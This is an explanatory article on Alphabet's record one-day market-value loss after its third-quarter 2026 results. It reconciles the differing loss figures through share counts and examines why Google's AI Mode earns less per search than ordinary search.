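# Alphabet's $482 billion one-day fall in market value after its third-quarter 2026 results

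## What Alphabet reported and what happened to its shares

Alphabet is the American company that owns Google, YouTube and the cloud computing business Google Cloud. On Wednesday 28 October 2026 it published its results for the third quarter (July to September). The next day its publicly traded Class A shares, which carry one vote each, fell 12.6%, their worst day since trading began in 2004. The fall erased roughly half a trillion dollars of market value (the share price multiplied by the number of shares), though reports differ on the exact amount. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) put the loss at nearly $500 billion that evening, and *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it at more than $500 billion the next day. The figure of $482 billion became a headline on 4 November, when *Is AI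 Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) discussed what the sell-off meant for Google's AI search.

The results looked strong, with revenue up by a quarter and operating income up by 30%. Explaining the fall requires some background on how Google makes its money and how much investors had expected it to make.

### How Google earns money from a search

When someone searches for running shoes, Google runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who have bid on those words. The winners' ads appear on the results page alongside the unpaid links. An advertiser usually pays only if the person clicks, and the price of the click depends on rival bids and on Google's estimate of how useful the ad is. Searches vary widely in value. A question about the height of a mountain may attract no advertisers, while a search for car insurance can bring in several dollars from one click.

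Search revenue is therefore the number of paid clicks multiplied by the average price of a click. Suppose 1,000 searches lead to 50 paid clicks at $2 each. Google earns $100, or an average of ten cents a search, which the industry calls monetization. If searches then rise to 1,200 but paid clicks rise only to 54 at the same price, revenue grows 8% to $108 while monetization falls to nine cents. A company can thus truthfully report record use of its search engine and still disappoint people who want to know what that use earns.

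*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), an account of Alphabet's quarterly filing, reports that third-quarter paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the cost per click rose 4%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 12%, which is what Alphabet reported for search. Paid clicks grew 11% over the first nine months of the year, including the weaker third quarter, so they must have grown faster than that in the first half.

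Alphabet reports this money under "Google Search and other", which is almost all advertising. It made up about half of the company's revenue in the quarter, down from about 55% a year earlier, because Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services to businesses, grew much faster.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google has added AI-written answers to search in two forms. AI Overviews, which Google opened to US users in May 2024, are short summaries at the top of an ordinary results page, which still carries links and ads. AI Mode, which Google opened to all US users in May 2025, is a separate conversational interface that gives long answers and lets users ask follow-up questions, much like a chatbot. It also carries ads, which Google extended to ten more countries in the week of the results, as Rijo noted.

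On the third-quarter earnings call, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional search queries, and that one in five AI Mode queries involves voice, images or documents. Kanchwala also reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Pichai said Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into a single experience.

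That merging has gone on for more than a year. In June 2025 Google began testing an AI Mode button in its home page search bar, and in December 2025 it began a worldwide test on phones that let people move straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode. Google has been less clear about the end result. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted that AI Mode would become the default way to search. Two days later he denied saying it would replace the main search engine. In July 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) described "one seamless search experience" across the two AI products. Still, the company distinguishes ordinary search from AI Mode when it discusses what each earns, and that distinction came up on the October call.

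### Why the forecasts matter more than the results

Before a large company reports, analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of its revenue, its profit and often the results of its separate businesses. Data firms such as FactSet and Zacks average these forecasts to produce the "consensus". Investors trade on such expectations for weeks beforehand, so by the day of the report the expected growth is already reflected in the share price, or "priced in". Investors then learn from the difference between the results and the forecasts, and from what the company says about the future. If they expected revenue to grow 25% and it does, that figure tells them nothing new.

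Alphabet earned $2.12 per share in the third quarter of both 2024 and 2026, but the first result counted as a success and the second as a bad miss because analysts' forecasts had risen. In 2024, the average forecast was $1.83, according to a Zacks survey of 17 analysts reported by AP (2024). By 2026, it was about $3.01. Alphabet's third-quarter 2025 results help to explain the rise. It earned $2.87 per share against a forecast of $2.26, according to AP's *Alphabet* (2025), and analysts raise their forecasts for a company that beats them by that much.

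Beating expectations lifted the shares of other companies that reported at about the same time. The chip-equipment maker KLA rose 5.5% on 29 October after its profit beat expectations, and Norwegian Cruise Line rose 13.4% after beating on both profit and revenue.

Consensus estimates are a rough benchmark, though, for two reasons that apply to Alphabet's quarter. Data firms poll different analysts and get slightly different averages, and investors often care more about one line of the accounts than about the total.

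The results below are from Alphabet's earnings report, as given in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The forecasts for revenue and earnings per share are from Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), and the Google Cloud forecast is from TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). The last column has an entry only where a consensus figure is known.

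| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.58 billion | +25% | $127.97 billion |
| Search revenue | $63.35 billion | +12% | – |
| Google Cloud revenue | $30.71 billion | +103% | $29.57 billion |
| Operating income | $40.58 billion | +30% | – |
| Earnings per share | $2.12 | −26% | about $3.01 |

Operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, rose while earnings per share fell. This was mainly because earnings per share also include gains and losses on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Those stakes lost $8.7 billion in the quarter after a large gain the year before.

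Total revenue missed the consensus by $0.4 billion, or 0.3%. A miss that small would not normally reduce a company's value by an eighth, but it combines two larger gaps. Google Cloud brought in about $1.1 billion more than analysts expected, so the rest of the company, which is mostly advertising, must have fallen short by about $1.5 billion. That figure is only an estimate, because the forecasts for total revenue and Cloud revenue may come from different polls.

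Advertising growth also slowed. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*), 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Growth in YouTube's advertising revenue fell from 13% in the second quarter to 9% in the third. Huamani reported that both third-quarter figures were lower than some analysts had expected. A year earlier, third-quarter search revenue of $56.57 billion had beaten an estimate of $54.99 billion, according to investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025).

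### 28 and 29 October

Like many large American companies, Alphabet publishes its results after the US stock market closes at 4 p.m. Eastern time, so that investors can read them before the next full day of trading. On Wednesday 28 October, it published them within minutes of the close. Li (2026) posted a first report, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*, at 4:03 p.m.

An earnings call followed the same evening. On these calls, which the public can follow by webcast, executives present the quarter's results and then take questions from analysts, as the transcript in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) shows. Alphabet held that call at 4:30 p.m. Eastern, and Alphabet (2026) scheduled the second-quarter call for the same time, after the release of the written results. The call matters to a share price because executives explain the figures and discuss spending and demand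 in the quarters ahead, which the table of results doesn't show.

Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years, that the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, had reached a billion users, and that Google was working to add capacity to meet demand for its cloud services. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, said search revenue had slowed partly because AI Mode currently earns less from its queries than ordinary search does. He also cited currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said Alphabet still expected its capital spending on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets to "increase significantly" in 2027.

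Investors can trade shares electronically after the market closes, though there are fewer buyers and sellers than during the day. *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (Love and Alba, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares were down more than 10% by 6:12 p.m. At 6:29 p.m. Huamani gave the price as $289.95.

The Class A shares closed at $283.82 on Thursday, down 12.6%, which implies a Wednesday close of about $325 and a loss of about $41. Roughly $35 of that loss came by 6:29 on Wednesday evening, within two and a half hours of the results and before regular trading reopened. The timing does not separate the effect of the written results from the effect of the call, because investors had both by then, and Huamani was already quoting Ashkenazi's remarks.

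Four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on Thursday, so a general slump in share prices cannot account for Alphabet's fall. The index still slipped 0.3%, its first loss in four days, and would have done better without Alphabet, according to AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The index gives the largest companies the most weight, and Alphabet is one of the largest. The Nasdaq composite, in which technology companies weigh more heavily, fell 1.4%. AP did, however, describe wider worries about whether the AI industry's spending would pay off and about the rising cost of borrowing to fund it.

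Press reports named two disappointments, slower search growth and cash burn. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) also mentioned "AI cash burn" in its summary. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reported that search growth had weakened for two quarters in a row and gave AI Mode's lower earnings as one of the reasons. EconoTimes compared Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital spending with its $42.3 billion of operating cash flow. The difference, free cash flow, was about minus $9.1 billion.

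## How the loss is counted and where it ranks

Reports give the same percentage for Alphabet's fall but different dollar amounts. *Google Parent Alphabet Loses About $500 Billion in a Day* (Mones, 2026) lists four figures for the same day: about $479 billion from BigGo Finance, $482 billion from Yahoo Finance, $499.8 billion from Fox Business and about $500 billion from NBC News. The lowest and highest are about $21 billion apart.

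All four figures should come from multiplying the fall in the share price by the number of shares. The share price is public, so the reports must differ either in when they took it or in the number of shares they used.

### The fall in one share

According to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), the Class A shares closed at $324.89 on Wednesday, up $4.31 that day. They closed at $283.82 on Thursday, down $41.07, or 12.64%.

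Loss figures from earlier on Thursday were higher because the shares recovered slightly before the close. EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figures of a $281.37 share price and a $511 billion loss at 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the market opened. Slashdot's *Alphabet Heads For a $500 Billion Drop In Market Value* (2026) quotes a Yahoo Finance article, written during trading, that put the loss at $524 billion at its worst. Timing cannot explain much of the difference between the four figures above, though, because Mones gives them all as full-day losses.

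### The number of shares

Alphabet has three classes of common stock. Class A shares have one vote each and trade as GOOGL. Class C shares have no votes and trade as GOOG. Class B shares have ten votes each, belong mainly to the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and do not trade on an exchange. A full count of the company's market value still includes Class B shares, normally at the Class A price because each can be converted into one Class A share.

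Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to the US securities regulator, lists 5,868 million Class A shares, 835 million Class B and 5,527 million Class C on 15 July 2026, a total of 12,230 million. A fall of $41.07 a share makes the loss $502 billion, taking Alphabet's market value from about $3.97 trillion to $3.47 trillion.

Dividing each published loss by $41.07 gives the number of shares it implies:

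| Source of the figure | Loss | Shares implied |
|---|---|---|
| BigGo Finance | $479 billion | 11.66 billion |
| Yahoo Finance | $482 billion | 11.74 billion |
| Fox Business | $499.8 billion | 12.17 billion |
| NBC News | about $500 billion | about 12.17 billion |
| Full count in Alphabet's filing | $502 billion | 12.23 billion |

The filing supports the figures near $500 billion, and so do two other sources. Google Finance showed a market value of $4.11 trillion after the close on 23 September, with the Class C shares at $334.98, which implies about 12.3 billion shares. Xinhua reported third-quarter income for common stockholders of $26.17 billion, or $2.12 a share, which also implies about 12.3 billion shares. This second count is slightly high because it includes shares that Alphabet has promised but not yet issued, such as those it owes to employees.

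The difference between $499.8 billion and $502 billion may come from the Class C price. Class C shares usually trade a little below Class A, and if they fell by about $40.60 instead of $41.07, the full count gives almost exactly Fox Business's $499.8 billion.

The lower figures are harder to explain. Yahoo's $482 billion leaves out about 490 million shares, or 4% of the company. Three possible reasons fail when checked against the filing:

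- **Leaving out Class B.** This would remove 835 million shares and bring the loss down to $468 billion, which is too low.
- **Using an old share count.** The smallest total in the filing for any date since the end of 2024 is 12,088 million, and that still gives $496 billion.
- **Pricing Class C separately.** Class C shares would have to have fallen only about $37, or roughly 11.5%. The two classes track each other too closely for that to be likely. Their highest prices of the past year, $408.61 for Class A and $404.44 for Class C, are about 1% apart.

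Dividing Bloomberg's morning figure of $511 billion by the $43.52 fall in the share price at that moment also gives 11.74 billion shares. Slashdot's excerpt shows that Yahoo Finance used Bloomberg data for at least some of its calculations that day, so the two probably share a count. It is unclear where Bloomberg got its count. BigGo's figure may have the same origin, since 11.7 billion shares at Wednesday's price are worth about $3.8 trillion, and 12.6% of that is $479 billion.

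The $482 billion in the November headline is therefore probably about $20 billion too low. Rijo, who used that figure, also pointed out a much larger error in an Android Authority headline, which referred to a "$500M stock drop". A $500 million loss would be a fall of only about four cents per Alphabet share.

Another easy mistake is to calculate the loss from the share count on the Google Finance page for the Class C shares. The page shows the market value of the whole company, but its count of 5.53 billion shares covers Class C alone. Multiplying that count by the fall in share price gives a loss of only $227 billion.

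### Three ways to rank the fall

News reports usually rank such losses in dollars, and by that measure Alphabet's fall is the second largest on record for a US-listed company, after Nvidia's on 27 January 2025. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI systems, and its shares fell 17% that day because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a model that performed close to the best American ones and had reported a very low training cost.

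Reports differ on Nvidia's loss too. NBC News put it at $589 billion, according to Mones, Yahoo Finance at $593 billion, and Quasim (2026), in *Alphabet loses nearly $500 billion in market value*, at $598 billion. The ranking is the same whichever figures are used. The lowest figure for Nvidia is well above the highest for Alphabet, even at Thursday's low point, and the lowest for Alphabet is well above the $400 billion that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, lost on 22 June 2026, previously the second-largest loss. Yahoo Finance calculated that Alphabet would have had to close roughly 15% down, at about $274.75, to take the record from Nvidia.

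Ranking the losses by percentage gives a different order. A percentage shows how much of an investor's holding was lost, regardless of how many shares the company has. Meta's one-day loss in February 2022 was less than half of Alphabet's in dollars, but it was more than a quarter of Meta's value.

A third measure compares the loss with the value of the whole US stock market. US-listed companies were worth about $62 trillion at the end of 2024, when the S&P 500 stood near 5,880. The index closed near 7,744 on 28 October 2026, based on figures in AP's market report. If the market's total value rose in line with the index, it had reached about $82 trillion, and Alphabet's loss was about 0.6% of that.

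The table below applies all three measures to some of the largest losses. Where possible, the dollar figures are the fall in share price multiplied by the company's total number of shares. The figures for SpaceX and for Alphabet in July come from Yahoo Finance. If Yahoo used the same low share count for Alphabet in July as in October, the full count would raise the July loss from $275 billion to about $286 billion. The list is incomplete below second place, and it includes Intel's fall in 2000 as an older loss for comparison. A dash marks a missing figure.

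| Company and date | Dollars | Percentage | Share of US market (estimate) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 27 January 2025 | $593 billion | 17% | 0.9% | DeepSeek's low-cost AI model |
| Alphabet, 29 October 2026 | $502 billion | 12.6% | 0.6% | Third-quarter results |
| SpaceX, 22 June 2026 | $400 billion | – | 0.5% | – |
| Microsoft, 29 January 2026 | $357 billion | 10% | 0.5% | Results showing heavy AI spending and slightly slower cloud growth |
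| Apple, 3 April 2025 | $311 billion | 9% | 0.5% | New US tariffs on imports |
| Alphabet, 23 July 2026 | $275 billion | 6–7% (estimate) | 0.3% | Second-quarter results and spending plans |
| Meta, 3 February 2022 | $232 billion | 26% | 0.5% | First fall in Facebook's daily users, and a weak forecast |
| Intel, 22 September 2000 | $91 billion | 22% | 0.6% | Warning of weak sales |

The percentage for Alphabet's July fall is an estimate because it assumes a starting price. A loss of $275 billion is about $23 a share, and Alphabet had sold new shares in June at about $353. The table uses the S&P 500's October level to calculate the two summer 2026 losses as a share of the market. The index set its record in October, so those two entries may be slightly low.

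Alphabet's October fall ranks second in dollars but fourth in percentage terms, behind Meta, Intel and Nvidia. Meta's fall, seventh in dollars, is the largest in percentage terms. As a share of the whole market's value, Alphabet's loss is level with Intel's, although Intel lost less than a fifth as many dollars. Alphabet's loss is very slightly larger than Intel's on the full share count and very slightly smaller on Yahoo's count. The estimate is too rough to separate them, because the total value of the market does not follow the S&P 500 exactly, especially over 26 years. Nvidia's fall is clearly the largest both by this measure and in dollars.

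The best measure depends on the question. The dollar figure shows how much wealth shareholders lost on paper. The loss as a share of the whole market's value shows how much it mattered to investors as a group, including the many people who own Alphabet through index funds. The percentage fall in the company's value best shows how far investors changed their minds about it, and allows a fair comparison with the company's past.

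### Alphabet's own record

Alphabet's previous worst day by percentage was in March 2020, when its shares fell 11.63%, according to CNBC figures that Mones cites. Investors were selling almost everything that day as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and Alphabet did no worse than the average large company, with the S&P 500 down about 12%. In October 2026 most other shares rose, so the fall was specific to Alphabet.

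Alphabet was worth a little over $800 billion in March 2020, so a fall of 11.63% cost its shareholders about $97 billion. The 2026 fall was only one percentage point larger but cost them five times as much.

Bespoke Investment Group, a market research firm, compared the fall with how Alphabet's stock had moved after earlier earnings reports. The worst earlier drop was nearly 10%, in July 2008, according to Slashdot's excerpt from Yahoo Finance. Google was then worth about $170 billion, so it lost roughly $16 billion.

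Alphabet's previous record one-day loss in dollars was about $275 billion, on 23 July 2026, the day after its second-quarter results, when investors were already worried about its spending. The October loss of $482 billion was about 75% larger.

A record loss in dollars is weak evidence that something unusual has happened to Alphabet, because the same percentage fall erases more dollars as a company grows. The percentage fall is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the company's size, and it was the largest in more than 5,500 trading days since 2004, including those during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

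### Why the largest losses are recent

Yahoo Finance, using Bloomberg data, counted 18 occasions in 2026 up to 28 October on which a US-listed company lost $200 billion or more in a day, or one every two to three weeks. Alphabet's fall the next day was therefore at least the nineteenth. There were 13 such losses in 2025 and none before 2022.

The main reason is that the largest companies have become much larger. The dollar loss is the company's value multiplied by the percentage fall, so as values rise, a smaller percentage fall is enough to produce a $200 billion loss. In July 2008 Google could not have lost $200 billion even if its shares had become worthless. When Apple became the first US company worth $1 trillion, in 2018, a loss of that size would have required a 20% fall. On 28 October 2026, with Alphabet worth $3.97 trillion, a fall of about 5% was enough. Shares in large technology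 companies quite often fall by 5% after disappointing results but rarely by 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to record gains. On 9 April 2025, when the US government paused many of its new tariffs, Nvidia gained about $440 billion of market value in one day. Gains of that size were also impossible ten years earlier. A list of losses alone can therefore make markets seem more fragile than before when the companies in them have simply grown.

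Company size may not fully explain why such large losses have become more common. Losses of $200 billion or more came about two-thirds more often in 2026 than in 2025, while share prices rose by much less. But a modest rise in value can push many more falls over the threshold, because falls of 5% are much more common than falls of 6% or 7%. Investors may also have become more nervous about AI, which now affects the prospects of most of the largest companies. The yearly counts alone cannot separate the two effects. Comparing percentage falls for the same companies over several years would be a better test.

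Daily rankings also favor bad news that arrives all at once. Four of the eight falls in the table followed quarterly results, which investors mostly react to within a single trading day. Slower declines can erase more value without making such a list. Yahoo Finance estimated during trading on Thursday, 29 October, that Alphabet had lost about $1.4 trillion since its record in May, and only about a third of that loss came that day.

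### What shareholders lost and what Alphabet did not

Market value is an estimate based on the latest trades, so when it falls, no money leaves the company and nobody else receives it. The fall in Alphabet's share price did not reduce the company's cash and easily sold securities, which totaled $242 billion at the end of June, about half of the $482 billion its shareholders lost on paper in a day.

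The fall does not appear in Alphabet's profits either. Its reported profit drops when its stakes in other companies lose value, but not when its own shares do, because those shares belong to its investors. According to its accounts, Alphabet's assets minus its debts came to $640 billion at the end of June. Just before the fall, investors valued the company at six times that amount, mostly because of the profits they expected it to earn in future years. The fall is the amount by which they lowered that valuation overnight.

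The quarter's negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion was money that left the company. News reports often mention it alongside the $482 billion fall in market value, which involved no payment by Alphabet.

For shareholders, the loss is real but most of it is unrealized, which means that it exists only on paper until they sell. Suppose three people each owned 100 Class A shares on Wednesday evening. Each holding was worth $32,489 then and $28,382 a day later, a fall of $4,107. What happens next depends on when they bought and whether they sell:

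- The first bought at the lowest price of the past year, $267.67, and sells at Thursday's close. She makes a profit of $1,615 on her investment, although she would have made much more a day earlier.
- The second bought at the year's highest price, $408.61, and also sells. He realizes a loss of $12,479, of which only a third arose on Thursday.
- The third does not sell. She has realized nothing, and she may gain or lose depending on where the price goes.

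Total realized losses would therefore be quite different from $500 billion. Nobody publishes a total for them, which would require knowing the purchase price of every share sold.

Most shares did not change hands. An average of 16.4 million Class C shares trade each day, according to Google Finance, or 0.3% of the class. Trading is much heavier after results, but even ten times the average would be only 3%. The price in those trades sets the value of every other share, including the Class B shares, which never trade and account for about $34 billion of the $502 billion. Market value overstates what all the shareholders could get by selling together, because trying to sell 12 billion shares would push the price far lower.

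At a lower share price, Alphabet must give employees more shares to provide the same pay. Its share-based pay was an expense of $14.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Alphabet has also begun selling new shares to help fund its spending, and in June it set up a program to sell up to $40 billion of them gradually at the market price. Raising $40 billion would take about 123 million shares at Wednesday's close and 141 million at Thursday's. The extra 18 million shares would reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company by about 0.15%.

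## What it means that AI Mode earns less

On the October earnings call, chief business officer Philipp Schindler gave investors a new reason to question how fast search advertising would grow. Search advertising accounts for about half of Alphabet's revenue.

### What Schindler said

An analyst asked why search revenue was not growing faster even though the number of searches was. According to *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026), Schindler replied that rapid growth in AI Mode queries had held revenue back because Google was seeing "lower monetization" there. He said he expected this monetization to improve over time.

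He listed exchange rates before AI Mode, calling them "the single largest driver of Search deceleration relative to Q2". He also mentioned weaker spending by Asian retailers and the end of a boost from the football World Cup. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, also treats AI Mode as one of several causes of the slowdown.

Schindler did not say how much less AI Mode earns or what share of searches it handles, and both numbers are needed to work out the effect on the average search. If AI Mode handles a share *s* of all searches and each one earns a fraction *g* less than an ordinary search, the average search earns a fraction *s* × *g* less than an ordinary one. The average is 5% lower if AI Mode handles 10% of searches and earns half as much on each. It is also 5% lower if AI Mode handles 5% of searches and earns nothing, or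 handles half of them and earns a tenth less. Schindler's statement fits all three cases, which would be very different situations for Google.

The average also falls as AI Mode grows, even if neither format earns less than before. This growth lowers total revenue only to the extent that people use AI Mode in place of ordinary search rather than to ask extra questions.

It is also unclear which unit Schindler meant. Ehsan takes it to be revenue per query, the usual measure. But someone using AI Mode may ask four questions in one conversation. If that conversation earns 20 cents, it earns 5 cents per query, which is half as much as an ordinary search that earns 10 cents, but the whole conversation earns twice as much as that search. AI Mode could therefore earn less than ordinary search per query but more per task.

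### Four factors in what a search earns

The average revenue from a search is the product of four numbers:

Revenue per search = share of searches that show ads × ads shown on each of those searches × chance of a click on each ad × price of a click

Google does not publish the real figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a quarter of ordinary searches show ads, with four ads each, a 5% chance of a click on each ad and a price of $2 a click. The average search then earns 10 cents. Suppose also that in AI Mode 20% of searches show ads, with three ads each, a 4.5% chance of a click on each ad and a price of $2.10 a click. The average search then earns 5.7 cents, which is 43% less. Revenue per search falls this much because the changes multiply, even though no single factor falls by more than a quarter and the price of a click rises.

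Google's announcements show one reason AI Mode fell behind on the first factor, the share of searches that show ads. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*, reported on 29 October that Google was taking AI Mode ads outside the United States for the first time. The third quarter had ended on 30 September, so during the quarter ordinary searches in other countries carried ads and AI Mode searches did not. The larger the share of AI Mode searches made outside the United States, the more of the gap this explains.

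The kind of question people ask also affects how much AI Mode earns. Schindler said that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", an advertising term for the early research people do before deciding what to buy. Someone who asks how running shoes affect the knees is further from a purchase than someone who types in a shoe's name and size, and fewer advertisers will bid to reach them. But AI Mode queries are also longer, and the extra detail can help Google find a suitable ad where a short query would have matched none. Google already makes a similar argument for AI Max, a tool that uses AI to match ads to searches beyond the keywords an advertiser has chosen. It claims that AI Max reaches searches that used to be hard to monetize (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*).

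AI Mode probably shows fewer ads than an ordinary results page, which can show several above the links and more below them. Ehsan suggests that a long conversational answer leaves less room for ads, though Schindler did not give this explanation. Follow-up questions could make up for the lost space by providing new places for ads. Google is introducing "multi-turn" ads in the United States, which appear during longer conversations.

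A full answer could also make people less likely to click. Someone comparing two phones may find the comparison in the answer and not need to visit a shop's website. But someone who has narrowed the choice over several questions may be readier to buy and more likely to click on an ad for the phone they've chosen. Each ad also competes with fewer others on the screen.

The price of a click could move either way. Advertisers bid according to how many sales they expect from a click, so they will pay less for people who are still researching. They may also bid cautiously until Google shows that ads in the new format lead to sales. But if AI Mode has fewer places for ads and the same number of advertisers want them, competition pushes the price up.

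Of these effects, only the lack of ads abroad follows directly from what Google has announced. The others are plausible, but there are no public figures for their size.

### What Google has said about AI Overviews

Google has said that AI Overviews, by contrast, earn money at approximately the same rate as traditional search ads. It began showing ads in them in the United States in October 2024. Schindler made the claim on 4 February 2025, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. He repeated it on a later earnings call, after AI Mode had launched, and by then AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, described it as his "mantra-like" response to questions about money.

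These statements are consistent with what Schindler said in October 2026. An AI Overview appears on a page that still has the usual ad slots, so Google can lose some clicks to the summary and still earn money from those ads, whereas AI Mode replaces the page. News reports that "AI search" earns less are therefore broader than Schindler's statement, because "AI search" also includes AI Overviews.

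The claim about AI Overviews is also hard to check. "Approximately the same rate" could mean that a search earns the same with a summary as without one, or that searches with summaries earn about as much as other searches on average. The second is weaker evidence, because Google does not choose at random which searches get a summary. Google is also merging the two products, which makes the distinction between them less clear. Someone who reads an AI Overview and taps through to ask a follow-up question moves in one visit from the format that Google says earns about the same to the one it says earns less.

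### Studies of clicks on AI answers

Outside researchers can measure what people click on, but not Google's revenue from each search. Most of their studies cover AI Overviews, and most count clicks on unpaid links, which earn Google nothing.

In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

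The study recorded real behavior, but it does not prove that summaries halved clicks. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people who ask a simple question may click less whether or not they see a summary. An experiment that hid summaries from a random group of users would show how much the summaries themselves reduce clicks, if at all.

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tracked 3,119 informational search terms across 42 client organizations from June 2024 to September 2025. For searches with an AI Overview, the share of ad views that led to a click fell from 19.7% to 6.3%. The share for unpaid links fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

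If every search had followed that pattern, Schindler's claim about AI Overviews would be very hard to believe. But Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, points out that Seer's results apply only to the searches it examined, and that informational searches tend to get fewer clicks anyway. These searches also earn Google relatively little, so a large fall in clicks on them could have a small effect on total revenue, especially if searches for products held up.

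Other data are less consistent. Google argues that AI answers mostly remove "bounce clicks", where a person opens a page and goes straight back to the results. Search Engine Journal compared this explanation with first-quarter figures from Advanced Web Ranking, a company that tracks search results. The share of people who clicked rose for the top five positions on desktop computers but fell for the top position on phones. These figures cover all searches, with or without an AI Overview, so they neither support nor refute Google's explanation.

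Visits to publishers have fallen more clearly. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, cites data from about 2,000 publications tracked by the analytics firm Chartbeat, where traditional search fell from roughly 16% to 10% of referrals. It also cites an analysis of more than 400 news publishers, in which Google web search's share of traffic fell from 51% in 2023 to 27% in the last quarter of 2025. A share can fall because other sources of traffic have grown, so neither figure measures the number of lost visits. They are even weaker evidence about ads, since a person who no longer opens a news article may still click on an ad.

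There is little evidence on AI Mode itself. In a 2025 usability study by search consultant Kevin Indig, 37 people completed about 250 tasks in AI Mode. The median task led to no clicks to outside websites, and people who did click were mostly trying to buy something. This fits Schindler's account that many AI Mode queries are early research, and it suggests that the clicks advertisers value most are the most likely to remain. But the group was small, the researchers set the tasks, and Google has changed AI Mode's ads since then.

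### What the quarterly filing shows

Alphabet's quarterly filing has the best public evidence of how the slowdown came about. It splits the 12% growth in search revenue into an 8% rise in paid clicks and a 4% rise in the average cost per click.

The cost per click is the last of the four factors above. The number of paid clicks combines the other three with the number of searches. Alphabet publishes the number of ads it shows on partner websites but not in search, so nobody outside the company can separate the three factors.

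Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years but did not give the rate. Without it, we cannot tell from the filing whether the average search earned more or less than a year earlier. The table gives the change in clicks and in revenue per search for several possible rates.

| If searches grew by | Paid clicks per search | Revenue per search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3% | +7% |
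| 8% | no change | +4% |
| 12% | −4% | no change |
| 16% | −7% | −3% |
| 20% | −10% | −7% |

Revenue per search therefore fell only if searches grew by more than 12%. If they grew by 8% to 12%, people clicked on fewer ads per search, but higher ad prices made up for it.

Growth in paid clicks slowed to 8% in the third quarter from 12% or 13% in the first half, a range implied by the nine-month figure of 11%. Growth in the cost per click seems to have held steady, since it was 4% both in the third quarter and over the nine months. The growth in searches was accelerating at the same time, so the trend in paid clicks per search must have worsened, whatever the exact growth rate of searches. This is what one would expect if more searches were moving to a format that produces fewer ad clicks.

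But much of the slowdown in paid clicks could have come from the higher base set a year earlier, without any change in how people use search. Paid clicks grew 7% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 4% in the second, according to VectorShift's summary of Alphabet's third-quarter results that year.

The filing has other limits as evidence about AI Mode. Alphabet does not report clicks separately for AI Mode, pages with AI Overviews and other results pages. As Rijo notes, its count of paid clicks also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, where people may click more or less for reasons unrelated to AI answers. The cost per click is an average, so it would rise if AI Mode removed mostly cheap clicks, even if no advertiser paid more.

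The filing also casts some doubt on Schindler's main explanation, that exchange rates were the largest cause of the slowdown. Exchange rates change how many dollars Google receives for a click paid for in euros or yen, but not how many people click. If he were right, the cost per click should have grown more slowly than in the second quarter. The published figures do not show this, but they do not rule it out either, because they are rounded to whole percentages and the nine-month average could hide a weak first quarter and a strong second.

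### The slowdown from 19% to 12%

Growth in search revenue rose throughout 2025 and peaked in the first quarter of 2026. Schindler said then that retail and finance were the main contributors and that the strength was "not due to a single driver", according to Search Engine Journal. After four quarters of acceleration, growth slowed in the second quarter and slowed more sharply in the third. Search revenue rose only slightly between those two quarters, from $63.27 billion to $63.35 billion, compared with more than 4% between the same quarters of 2025.

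Growth slowed partly because the previous year was strong. An article on the trading platform Webull made this point about the second quarter by combining two years of growth. The table does the same for the third quarter, using VectorShift's figures for 2025, when clicks and prices each rose 7%.

| Quarter of 2026 | Growth | Growth in the same quarter of 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
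| First | 19% | 10% | 31% |
| Second | 17% | 12% | 31% |
| Third | 12% | about 14.5% | 28% |

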